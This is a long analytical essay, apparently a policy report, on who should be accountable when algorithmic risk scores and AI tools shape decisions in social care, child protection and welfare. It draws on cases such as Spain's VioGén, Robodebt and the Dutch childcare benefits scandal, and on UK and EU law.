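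Beverly Walker, the department's director, ended the $366,000 programme in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". Eckerd Connects blamed errors in the department's data and said it recommended the scores for experienced, trained reviewers, not front-line caseworkers. Walker's predecessor, George Sheldon, had awarded the contract without competition and resigned that June. The inspector general found that he had broken conflict-of-interest rules over a no-bid contract with a Florida consulting company, but the finding concerned his business ties and did not hold him accountable for the children the tool had missed.

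After dropping the tool, the department set out to change how it indexes and links investigations, and considered asking for the power to keep records of unproven allegations. Those changes address the missing links, and would be as useful to a caseworker reading the file as to a model. The supplier said agencies in seven other states were using variants of the tool at the time.

### Spain and VioGén

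Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate the chance that a man will attack the same woman again. A police officer interviews the woman, looks at other evidence and answers 35 questions, such as whether the violence has escalated in the past six months. The program weights the answers and rates the risk, for most of its history as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. A woman at extreme risk gets police protection around the clock, while one at low risk gets little more than follow-up calls. In September 2026, there were 111,166 active and supervised cases (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*).

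Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how the police accepted the rating and she went home with no further protection. Her neighbours and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble but said nobody had interviewed them. A few days later she won a restraining order, which friends and family say her husband largely ignored. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer told him the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after the beating.

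The lawyer's reply shows how a rating can reassure, or at least discourage, people who never used the software. Judges have relied on these ratings too. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes another judge who refused to stop a father seeing his two daughters, partly because of a low rating. The father killed them in September 2018. But a judge in Malaga told the BBC that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women with low or negligible ratings.

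Officials told The New York Times that police accept VioGén's rating about 95 per cent of the time. This figure may be out of date, as the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* attributes it to a 2014 study. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) cites the same figure from an outside audit that relied on limited data. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has good answers about how the tool affects police decisions.

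The best available count of missed danger comes from reports by a Spanish judicial agency, which gave the ratings of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. The New York Times found that 55 of the 98, or 56 per cent, had a negligible or low rating. Among active cases in 2024, 83 per cent were at these levels. If the same share applied when police rated the 98 women, the system did better than guessing, because women with higher ratings made up 17 per cent of cases and 44 per cent of the deaths. A negligible or low rating would then mean that a woman's chance of being killed was about a third below average, by the formula given earlier for a missing flag.

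The ratings seem to have been informative, but not enough to justify sending a woman home without further questions. The estimate is rough, partly because police lower many ratings over time, which may make active cases look safer than new ones. Higher ratings also bring more protection, which may have saved some women and made the system look worse at spotting danger than it was. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others.

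The "low" rating looks less reliable when judged by repeat attacks. About 14 per cent of women rated low and 8 per cent of those rated negligible later reported further harm, compared with about 15 per cent of all cases. Protection may again have reduced the overall figure, but women rated low were still about as likely as average to report another attack, and the police were giving them much less help.

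Some wrong ratings began with the interview. A woman named Luz told The New York Times that police repeatedly rated her as low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything, and she knew some of the officers. Her rating rose to extreme only after she worked with a specialist lawyer. Police noted in a report that Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. An officer who sees a low rating can't tell whether the woman is fairly safe or has said very little.

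In 2020 González Escarraman's family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess her risk adequately and protect her. The ministry has continued to defend the system, pointing out that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 to 15 per cent of cases since 2007. But Spain also changed its laws and policing of domestic violence in this period, so the fall doesn't show how much VioGén contributed. According to the BBC, the ministry has rarely let academics use the data, and turned down a proposal for a confidential internal audit in 2018.

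In 2025, after these deaths, the ministry abolished VioGén's "negligible" level and connected the system to 11 court and prison databases, according to El Español's *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad* (2026). This removed the most reassuring label, but a woman who would have had that rating may get much the same protection under "low". Police can also open a case without a complaint from the victim, and El Periódico's *Violencia digital o agresiones a embarazadas* (2026) reports that 25 to 30 per cent of new cases now start this way. This matters because most of the women killed since 2007 had never been in the system.

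In January 2026 the ministry also announced a major revision of the questions. It plans to add questions about digital abuse, attacks during pregnancy, threats to kill the couple's children, and attempted strangulation. One of its experts calls attempted strangulation the main indicator of lethal violence where there has already been physical violence. González Escarraman had gone to the police in 2016 after her husband choked her. Researchers at Miguel Hernández University in Elche are checking which questions still predict violence and testing whether AI improves the ratings. Their director told El Español that the ministry will not allow an algorithm to decide alone (*VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas*, 2026).

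Women with low ratings are still being killed. La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026) reports one such killing, in Malaga province in January 2026. In October 2026 Madrid's regional government demanded an urgent review because four of the eight women killed there in 2025 were in VioGén, and all four had been rated low. Its justice minister said the algorithms don't work, but four deaths are too few to establish that. Even if the system still performed as it did for the 98 women, there would be about a one in ten chance that all four had been rated low.

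Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid* (2026) reports that only 132 of the Madrid region's 12,851 active cases, about 1 per cent, are rated at high or extreme risk, and that there is about one protection officer for every 100 women. Those officers could not give many more women close protection even if the ratings were better. A senior prosecutor calls the new VioGén a "good" tool but faces a similar shortage, because the specialist units that assess victims are overloaded or do not yet exist, according to Bolaños (2026) in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*.

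### Polish job centres and the meaning of an override rate

Poland began using software to sort unemployed people in 2014. A job centre clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers to 24 questions. The software then assigned the person one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. People in the third profile, those rated furthest from finding work, could get very little.

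Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to government figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published in 2015. People with a wrong profile and no clear way to challenge it lost out. No individual official answered for this. Poland's human rights commissioner took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that the government should have set out in a statute what data it would collect. The state audit office also criticised profiling as ineffective, and the government abolished it in 2019.

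An override rate alone can't show whether officials defer to the computer. Critics often cite figures like Poland's 0.58 per cent and Spain's 5 per cent as proof that they do, and the critics may be right, but the same rate can arise without any deference. Suppose that two police forces each rate 1,000 women, and officers in both change 50 of the ratings. In one force, the officers would have disagreed with exactly those 50 if they had judged every case first, so they didn't defer at all. In the other, they would have disagreed with 200 but let 150 of them stand. Both forces accept 95 per cent of ratings, and only a record of what the officers thought before they saw the computer's rating could distinguish them. The Danish trial had such a record, so it could show social workers changing their minds.

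Two assessments will also often agree by chance when most cases fall into one category. If an officer and a computer each placed 83 per cent of women at the lower levels, choosing them independently and at random, they would still agree about 72 per cent of the time on whether a woman belonged there.

Some disagreement never appears in the count. Researchers found that some Polish clerks adjusted the answers until the computer produced the profile they wanted, so their overrides looked like acceptance. Spanish officers could do the same when they answer VioGén's questions. The override that The Markup describes in Spain also lets officers raise a rating, so the figure doesn't cover officers who thought a woman's rating was too high.

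Clerks may also accept a classification they believe is wrong. In Poland, clerks had little time, and some feared how their supervisors would react if they changed a classification. This is a serious failure of oversight, but training clerks to recognise automation bias would not fix it.

It is more useful to know whether officials override the right ratings than how often they override them. If 40 of the 1,000 women have a wrongly low rating and officers raise 50 ratings at random, they will correct about two of the 40. If they raise 50 and correct 30 of the 40, the override rate is the same but their oversight is working well. The study of Allegheny County's faulty scores came close to this comparison because its researchers could recalculate the true scores. Neither Spain nor Poland has published anything similar. Even so, it is hard to believe that Polish clerks privately agreed with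 more than 99 per cent of the profiles, and something was probably stopping them from saying when they disagreed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority can later reclaim it. From 2013 the authority used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent those with the highest scores to an official for checking. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

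Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the official who did the check was not told why the score was high. An official who knows only that a family has been flagged as suspicious can't tell what evidence would clear them, and can usually find some fault in a complicated application. The authority could then make parents repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill.

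An algorithm was only partly to blame for the scandal. The all-or-nothing rule came from officials' reading of the law, which the highest administrative court accepted for years. The model also did not select all the victims. In one of the best-known cases, fraud investigators suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and the authority stopped payments to several hundred of its clients before establishing whether they had done anything wrong.

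Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and many lost their savings, homes or jobs. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,000 children from affected families who had gone into care, although its later research found no sign that children from affected families were more likely to go into care than those from comparable families.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts, and concluded that they had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the next election. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority had found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined it €2.75 million, which went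 to the state. The court had abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in 2019. The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler calculation. From 2015 the government compared the yearly income on people's tax records with the fortnightly income they had reported while claiming benefits. When the two did not match and the person gave no further evidence, the system divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights.

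The method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight she claimed benefits and assign her a debt, even though all her reports were true.

Compliance officers had previously investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for payslips. Robodebt removed most of this work and left people to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with records several years old. This was a different failure from automation bias, which involves an official relying too much on the computer. The government had saved money by removing officials from the process, so often none looked at the case.

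Senior officials also had reasons to doubt the method. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind did not comply with the law, and tribunal members later ruled against individual debts. The department did not appeal these rulings and continued to raise debts by the same method. Better-informed caseworkers could have done little about decisions made at that level.

Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of Australian inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Its 2023 report called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

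The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, referred several people for possible civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate the people Holmes had referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025. The government had stopped relying on averaging alone in 2019, and later repaid or cancelled the debts. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Taxpayers fund that compensation, so it does little to settle who should answer for a decision made by software.

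### The absence of English cases

When abuse or neglect kills or seriously harms a child in England, the local safeguarding partners may commission a child safeguarding practice review to establish what agencies can learn. Coroners can also publish reports on how to prevent further deaths. As of October 2026, no such review, coroner's report or regulator's finding appears to name an AI tool as contributing to harm in social care.

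This is weak evidence that the tools are safe. Most councils adopted them recently, and reviews often appear long after the events they describe. Reviewers may also have no reason to ask about software. If Owen's worker screened him out because a summary left out the burn, his file would contain the hospital letter and her decision, and the reviewer would probably conclude that she had failed to read his history. The reviewer could establish why she hadn't read it only if the council had kept a copy of what the software showed her that day.

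## Who should own the judgement, and what the rules require

A reviewer who blamed Owen's worker for not reading the letter about his burn would be right that the decision was hers, but the software may have influenced much of her reasoning. Without anyone planning it, an agency can end up with a worker answering for a judgement that software shaped.

### How responsibility moves to software

Owen's worker can accept a green band with one click, but she may have to explain herself if she disagrees with it. Allegheny County, for example, requires a supervisor's approval to close a referral with a very high score. A supervisor reviewing the month's decisions may also ask why a worker ignored a flag, but is much less likely to ask why she agreed with one. These checks may each be sensible, because a worker who dismisses a serious warning should have a reason, but she learns from them that only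 disagreement needs one. After a few hundred referrals, she may stop forming her own view before she looks at the screen, which leaves her with nothing to check the band against.

People can also take less responsibility when they share it. Suppose a screening worker who knows that nobody will check her work opens the old letters in 80 per cent of cases, leaving 20 per cent unread. The council then adds a reviewer and a manager. If all three were as careful as she had been, and each decided independently whether to look, only 0.8 per cent of letters would go unread. But if each assumes that the others have looked, and opens the letters in only 40 per cent of cases, the chance that nobody reads a letter is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent, slightly higher than when she worked alone. The real figure could be higher still, because all three may skip the same letter after seeing the same green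 band.

Similarly, the supplier may expect the council to test the tool on local cases, while the council assumes that the supplier has done so. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes this difficulty and lists four barriers to holding anyone to account for what computers do: many people contribute to a system, everyone expects software to have bugs, people can blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

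Sometimes an organisation makes the decision long before anything goes wrong. The Department of Health and Social Care's September guide for care providers describes microphones that monitor for disturbances at night and reduce the need for staff to look in on residents. Residents may well sleep better, but if a woman falls and the system doesn't pick up the sound, she was left alone because of a decision the home made when it bought the system and changed the rota, not one a carer made that night. The guide also describes AI monitoring as able to "think independently" much like a human, which makes it easier to forget that a manager chose to rely on it.

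CYP Now's *Responsible use of AI in social work with children and families* describes a survey of generative AI users, including social care and health service staff. Nearly half did not know who was accountable for the AI outputs they used at work, and half felt their employers had given them no clear guidance.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the reverse problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, protecting the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

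One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out. The light showed only whether the system was signalling the valve to open. Believing that the reactor had plenty of water, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident called the operators' actions the main factor that made it serious, but also criticised their training, procedures and control room design.

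An unlit warning light is very similar to a missing flag. In both cases, something inside the system left the display blank, and the person looking at it takes that to mean there is no problem.

Social workers could easily be in the operators' position. Eichler reports a warning from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute that, without clearer guidance and evaluation, social workers may carry a disproportionate share of the risk from errors in AI-generated text. Sarah Blackmore of Social Work England, the profession's regulator, said in a presentation that 86 per cent of social workers who graduated in the past five years had no specific preparation for using AI in practice. Blackmore (2026) also described social workers as responsible for the accuracy of their case recordings and for how they use AI, while calling for governance by employers and at national level.

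An agency that wants a worker to own the judgement has to let her make it. A rule that only makes her answerable would not change how much she defers to the software, so she could defer to it every day and still get all the blame when it fails.

### The argument for a named professional

The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The tool works only from records. It can't take account of anything that nobody wrote down, or that the agency did not connect to it.
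2. A risk model predicts a proxy, such as removal from home, and not the harm itself.
3. A decision to intervene in a family, or to close a case, needs reasons that the people affected can contest.
4. Only a person who has weighed the case can give those reasons, take questions about them and answer for them.
5. An identified professional should therefore make each of these judgements, record the reasons and answer for them.

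Better tools could weaken the points about records and proxies, which apply to the tools agencies have now. A system that listened to a home visit would have more information than the file contains. These points also show only that a score is incomplete, and a worker's knowledge is incomplete too. If they were the whole argument, the answer might be to buy more data.

Decisions would still need reasons even if the predictions were excellent. Suppose the software had linked the partner's old record to Owen's, raising his score from 6 to 23 per cent and turning the band red. If the council tells Owen's mother only that number, she can dispute the data but has no way to respond to the conclusion. If a social worker tells her that Owen has a bruise he won't talk about and once had a burn, she can explain both, show the hospital's account or say who was looking after him. Her answer might change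 the decision or make the social worker more worried.

A recent family court case involved the same problem, although nobody describes the tool as AI. In M v F, a father challenged a report by Cafcass, the body that advises English family courts on children's welfare, partly because its officer had used an assessment tool that Cafcass had not disclosed. Harcourt Chambers' *Sam Elliott in M v F [2026] EWFC 187 (B)* (2026), a note from the chambers of the mother's barrister, reports that the judge questioned the fairness of relying on unpublished tools that neither the parties nor the court could properly scrutinise. The father still lost, because the officer's independent recommendations did not rest on the tool alone and the judge found them sound.

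It is harder to see who would contest a decision to close a case. Owen is four, and his mother may be relieved to hear no more from the council. The person most likely to object is the nursery worker who phoned. *Working Together to Safeguard Children* (2023), the main statutory guidance for English agencies, expects councils to tell referrers what they decided and, where appropriate, why a case did not meet the threshold. If the council writes that it found no record of an earlier injury, someone at the nursery who remembers the burn can correct it, but nobody there could correct a low score. The reasons for closing a case are therefore at least as important as the reasons for opening one, although the family is less likely to ask for them.

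The claim that only a person can give reasons needs qualifying. A language model can write a fluent explanation for any score, but that explanation may have little to do with how the score was produced. An organisation can also answer for a decision, since a court can order a council to pay damages. But the council can explain why it closed Owen's case only through somebody who thought about him.

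Cornwall Council v M and F, another 2026 case, shows why a signature isn't enough. The council had applied for care orders for three children, and an independent social worker wrote expert reports. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026), she used Microsoft Copilot and said in oral evidence that it had generated one whole report from her notes. She maintained that the opinions were her own. Two reports still contained Copilot's comments on the drafting, including one that a version was more likely to withstand cross-examination.

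The judge had no significant concern about using AI for transcription, spelling and grammar. But the software had supplied the report's analysis and structure, and its language differed markedly from the way the expert spoke in court. The judge found a significant gap between the report and the expert's own voice and opinion. The judge also found that her evidence lacked rigour and clarity of thought, so the AI was only part of the reason the court could not give it significant weight. Still, the expert had put her name to the report and accepted responsibility for its contents, which is what a minimal rule about named professionals would require.

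### Whether human oversight works

Ben Green, who had tested risk scores with Yiling Chen, objected to this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Of the 41 policies he examined, some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies do harm because an agency can defend a bad tool by pointing to the person who makes the final decision.

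The evidence on omission errors supports much of this. In the laboratory, neither training nor a second person made people better at noticing what an automated aid had missed. New York City defends its algorithms by saying they make no final decisions, which is the kind of reassurance Green has in mind.

But Green's objection is mainly to using people as a safety device for software. Owen's worker should visit, ask questions and weigh what she learns because the council has to decide what to do about a child, with or without the software. Even if she is poor at detecting a faulty score, she may still be able to explain why a bruise needs a visit. Green's objection does apply if she has ten minutes, a summary and no access to the original documents, because she can then do little except approve or reject what is on the screen.

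Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public review and approval before they start. This fits well with naming a professional responsible for the judgement, and it would stop an agency from treating her name as evidence that the tool is safe. If a council can't show that its workers notice what the tool leaves out, it should fix the tool or stop using it, even if it has named someone.

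### Whether naming a worker protects everyone else

Making one person responsible for a decision is convenient for managers and suppliers. techUK, which represents technology companies, told the Department for Education that AI should support professional judgement, not replace it. That is a good principle, but it also serves suppliers' interests, because it makes almost any error the fault of the professional who failed to catch it.

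Holding a worker to account for her part, however, doesn't reduce what a manager or supplier has to answer for. It is fair to hold each of them responsible for what they could control, as in this version of Owen's case.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The tool did not search the housing notes | The managers who decided which systems to connect |
| The software could not read the scanned hospital letter | The supplier, if it did not disclose this; managers, if they knew and told nobody |
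| The screen showed "no other concerns found" after a partial search | The supplier that designed the message |
| The worker had ten minutes for the whole referral | The managers who set her workload |
| She had the letter and enough time, but did not open it | The worker |

A reviewer who looked only at the last row would blame the worker even if every other row was also true.

For this division to work, the supplier has to disclose the tool's error rates, what it cannot read and the purposes for which it was tested. The employer has to check those claims on its own cases, choose the threshold, train staff and give them time to read. Official guidance already recommends some of this. The UK government's guidance suggests that developers of analytics tools for children's services consider, before they start, how front-line staff could act on the results. The accompanying *Guidance for developing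 data analytics tools explainers* puts social workers' judgement and families' experience at the centre of design. Social Work England's *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (2025), a review by the Open University, calls for employers, developers and social workers to share the work of using AI responsibly.

A worker may carry more of the responsibility if she uses a tool her employer never approved. In Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*, Luke Geoghegan of the British Association of Social Workers says one reason for the association's guide to AI is that social workers will come across AI even where their employer hasn't introduced it. But a council that offers no approved tool, no guidance and too little time should expect some of its staff to find their own tools.

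In practice, the blame may still fall on whoever is easiest to identify, and that isn't always a front-line worker. English law requires every council with children's services to appoint a director to run them. In 2008 the children's secretary removed Haringey's director, Sharon Shoesmith, after the death of Peter Connelly, a toddler known to social workers there. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2011 that he had acted unlawfully because he had not given her a fair chance to respond. One of the judges remarked that accountability does not simply mean that heads must roll. Likewise, a screening worker can answer for her decision only if she gets a chance to explain what she did and did not see.

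### Whether the model should decide

If a model predicts harm better than workers do, letting workers overrule it could leave some children less safe. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing statistical predictions with clinical judgement about health and behaviour. The statistical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially more accurate in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

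Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book began this line of research, also gave the best-known reason for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he nearly always does. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs. Owen's bruise is a fact of this kind. But in 1989 Meehl, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, warned that people who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions. A worker who treats every family as an exception will do worse than the formula.

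The objection is serious, and how much it matters depends on the decision. Even if a score accurately predicts that Owen is likely to go into care, somebody still has to decide whether to visit today, whom to speak to and what would keep him safe. The best trial evidence also does not show that the score should decide alone. In the larger Colorado county, the estimates suggested that investigating the highest-scoring children would have made children no safer than leaving the decision to workers who could see the scores.

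An agency can sensibly let a score decide some things without a professional giving reasons, such as which closed cases a manager rereads each week. A wrong score then wastes an hour of the manager's time or leaves a case with only the attention it would have had anyway. Letting a low score end an enquiry is much riskier, because a child in danger may have nobody to complain on his behalf, while a family can complain about an unnecessary visit.

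### Professional standards and guidance in England

English law places the main duties on councils. Under the Children Act 1989, a council must make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child in its area is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. The Care Act 2014 imposes a similar duty for adults who need care, may be suffering abuse or neglect and can't protect themselves because of those needs. Both tests depend on what the council has reason to suspect. A low score doesn't remove a reasonable suspicion, so a council that suspects Owen's bruise came from an assault must act on it even if the tool rates the risk as low.

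*Working Together* comes closer to naming a person. It expects a council social worker to decide the next steps within one working day of a referral, and social workers to lead child protection enquiries. Councils must follow it unless they have a good reason not to. The 2023 edition has no specific rule on how much weight a social worker may give to a risk score.

Social Work England's 2019 professional standards hold each registered social worker personally accountable for the quality of her practice and her decisions. She must draw on a range of appropriate sources when she analyses risk, and keep records that show how she reached her decisions. The standards do not mention AI, but a worker who closed Owen's case on the basis of a green band would struggle to meet them. Procedures Online's *Artificial intelligence*, a manual for adult services, likewise applies the standards to AI, and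 notes that adult social care has no statutory guidance on it.

The regulator has considered whether it needs to do more. Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* describes the research it commissioned, including the Open University review of 119 articles and 44 other documents. The regulator's standards currently apply only to registered social workers. Councils may employ other staff to take the first call, and most care workers in England have no professional regulator.

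Scotland does regulate much of its care workforce. The Scottish Social Services Council (SSSC) tells workers that "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." According to its *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026), which adapts a Welsh guide, workers should check recommendations before acting on them, never use AI as their only source of information, and report problems to a manager at once. This advice is clear, easy to remember, and useful for a worker tempted to defer to AI. But a care assistant can check a recommendation only if her employer gives her access to something to check it against.

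In England, the departments responsible for children's and adults' social care published joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (Department for Education, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It is aimed mainly at councils and comes with a short guide for practitioners. It is non-statutory, so it does not have the force of *Working Together*. The departments expect to add more resources.

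The Department of Health and Social Care's press release *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) describes principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children in England, welcomed the guidance for keeping professional judgement central and added that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". Her point helpfully balances rules that address only the worker. The release promotes uses such as summarising case notes and searching complex case histories, but it does not mention scores that predict harm.

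The release also gives results from a pilot in Swindon, where an AI tool cut administrative time by 63 per cent. The average Care Act assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30. Some of the hour saved may previously have been spent taking notes. But social workers also learn from the conversation what the record leaves out, and a woman like Mrs Begum may take more than half an hour to mention her bank card. If the council wants a social worker to own the assessment, it should find out what she no longer learns in the shorter conversation.

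The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care providers in England, says in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that AI can enhance human decision-making but not replace it. It says providers must continuously monitor and evaluate AI outputs, and give people appropriate information about the part AI plays in their care.

Courts have begun to develop their own expectations. In the Cornwall case, the judge noted that experts must identify anyone else who carried out a test, examination or interview for their report, because there must be a clear and direct line of accountability. AI could be similar to such a third party, depending on how the expert used it. In another 2026 case, Abbott v MOD, the High Court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool because nobody could work out how the tool had produced its results.

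The judge in the Cornwall case also referred to guidance from the Academy of Experts, which lists summarising information as a "low risk" use of AI. That rating may be reasonable for an expert who has read all the papers, but it is a poor guide for a worker who relies on the summary to decide whether to read them. Shortly after the judgment, the Civil Justice Council recommended that experts in civil cases declare any use of AI that generates or influences the substance of a report.

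### Data protection law in the United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on significant decisions made about people solely by automated means. The previous law allowed these decisions only in a few circumstances. Since February 2026, an organisation has had more freedom to make them, provided it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

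These limits could apply differently to Owen's tools. The record-reading tool uses a hospital letter, which is health data. The risk model uses earlier referrals, his mother's age and her rent arrears, arguably none of which is sensitive data in the legal sense. The risk model could therefore fall under the looser rule, even though it is less informative.

Both sets of rules apply only if the decision is *solely* automated, which under the Act means that no human was meaningfully involved. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using data to evaluate or predict things about a person. A worker who only passes on a green band probably isn't meaningfully involved, while one who reads the file, phones the nursery and then agrees with the band clearly is. Many decisions will fall somewhere in between, and the log of what the worker opened may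 be the best evidence. According to Mayer Brown's *The Pensions Regulator Sets Out Seven Principles For Trustees' Use Of AI* (2026), the Information Commission, which enforces data protection law, has published draft guidance that requires human approval or oversight to be active and meaningful.

If a council persuades a court that its worker was meaningfully involved, the family loses the special right to contest an automated decision. The family can still complain, request its data and, in some cases, seek judicial review. But the council has a reason to add a person to the process and overstate her role, which is the misuse of human oversight Green warned about.

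The pensions guidance that Mayer Brown describes sets a clearer expectation than the social care rules for explaining decisions influenced by AI, which is odd given that a council may be deciding whether to visit a child. When AI significantly influences a decision, pension scheme trustees should be able to explain what the tool relied on, what checks people made, who made the decision, and why they accepted or rejected the output. They therefore need reasons for agreeing with the tool as well as for disagreeing with it.

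### The European Union

European Union law has a stricter test for when software has made the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to explain her score, and it described its method only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

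The court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in her protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the company that could explain it would have no duty to do so. Such a decision is generally lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises it and protects the person's interests.

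The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning could apply to a child protection agency whose workers nearly always follow a supplier's score. The family would have to show how strongly the workers drew on the score. A low override rate would help, but wouldn't be enough alone. The judgment isn't binding in England because the court decided it after the United Kingdom left the EU, but English courts may take it into account.

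In a 2025 case about another credit scorer, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. This is close to requiring reasons that a family can contest, but an explanation of how the software reached its result may not explain why the agency acted.

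Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, mentions automation bias by name. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A worker who fears her supervisor, or has no time to open the file, arguably lacks both authority and support.

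In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the law for focusing on suppliers and on awareness, when the causes of automation bias include the tool's design and the setting in which people use it. The laboratory evidence on omission errors supports their criticism. A supplier might satisfy Article 14 with an on-screen warning and still leave workers just as likely to miss what the tool has missed.

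Whether a social care tool counts as high-risk depends on what it does:

- A tool that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits and services is on the Act's list. This would cover software that helps to decide whether an older person qualifies for publicly funded care.
- A tool that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime is also on the list, which describes the purpose of Spain's VioGén.
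- Child protection screening does not appear by name. A model that helps to decide who gets early help may come under eligibility for services, but an investigation is hardly a service that a family applies for.
- A summarising tool may escape the high-risk duties even in a listed area if it only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk. That exemption is not available if the tool profiles people.
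- An alert that follows a rule written entirely by a person, such as three referrals in a year, falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

The most obvious gap is the summary that leaves out a burn. Preparing a file for someone else to assess seems like a minor task, but it matters much more if the assessor stops reading the file. The duties for the listed uses are also not yet in force. An amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act does not govern English councils' use of these tools in England, although a supplier that sells in both England and the EU may build one product that complies with it.

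### Who the rules name

| Rule | Who carries the duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Children Act 1989 and Care Act 2014 | The council | Which person decides on a referral |
| *Working Together* (2023) | A council social worker, for next steps and child protection enquiries | How far she may rely on software |
| Social Work England's standards | Each registered social worker, for her own decisions | The duties of suppliers and unregistered staff |
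| CQC's principles | The care provider | Which member of staff checks the output |
| UK data protection law | The organisation that controls the data | Who has to be involved in the decision |
| EU AI Act | The supplier, for design; the organisation using the system, for choosing people to oversee it | Whether those people make the decision or explain it to the family |

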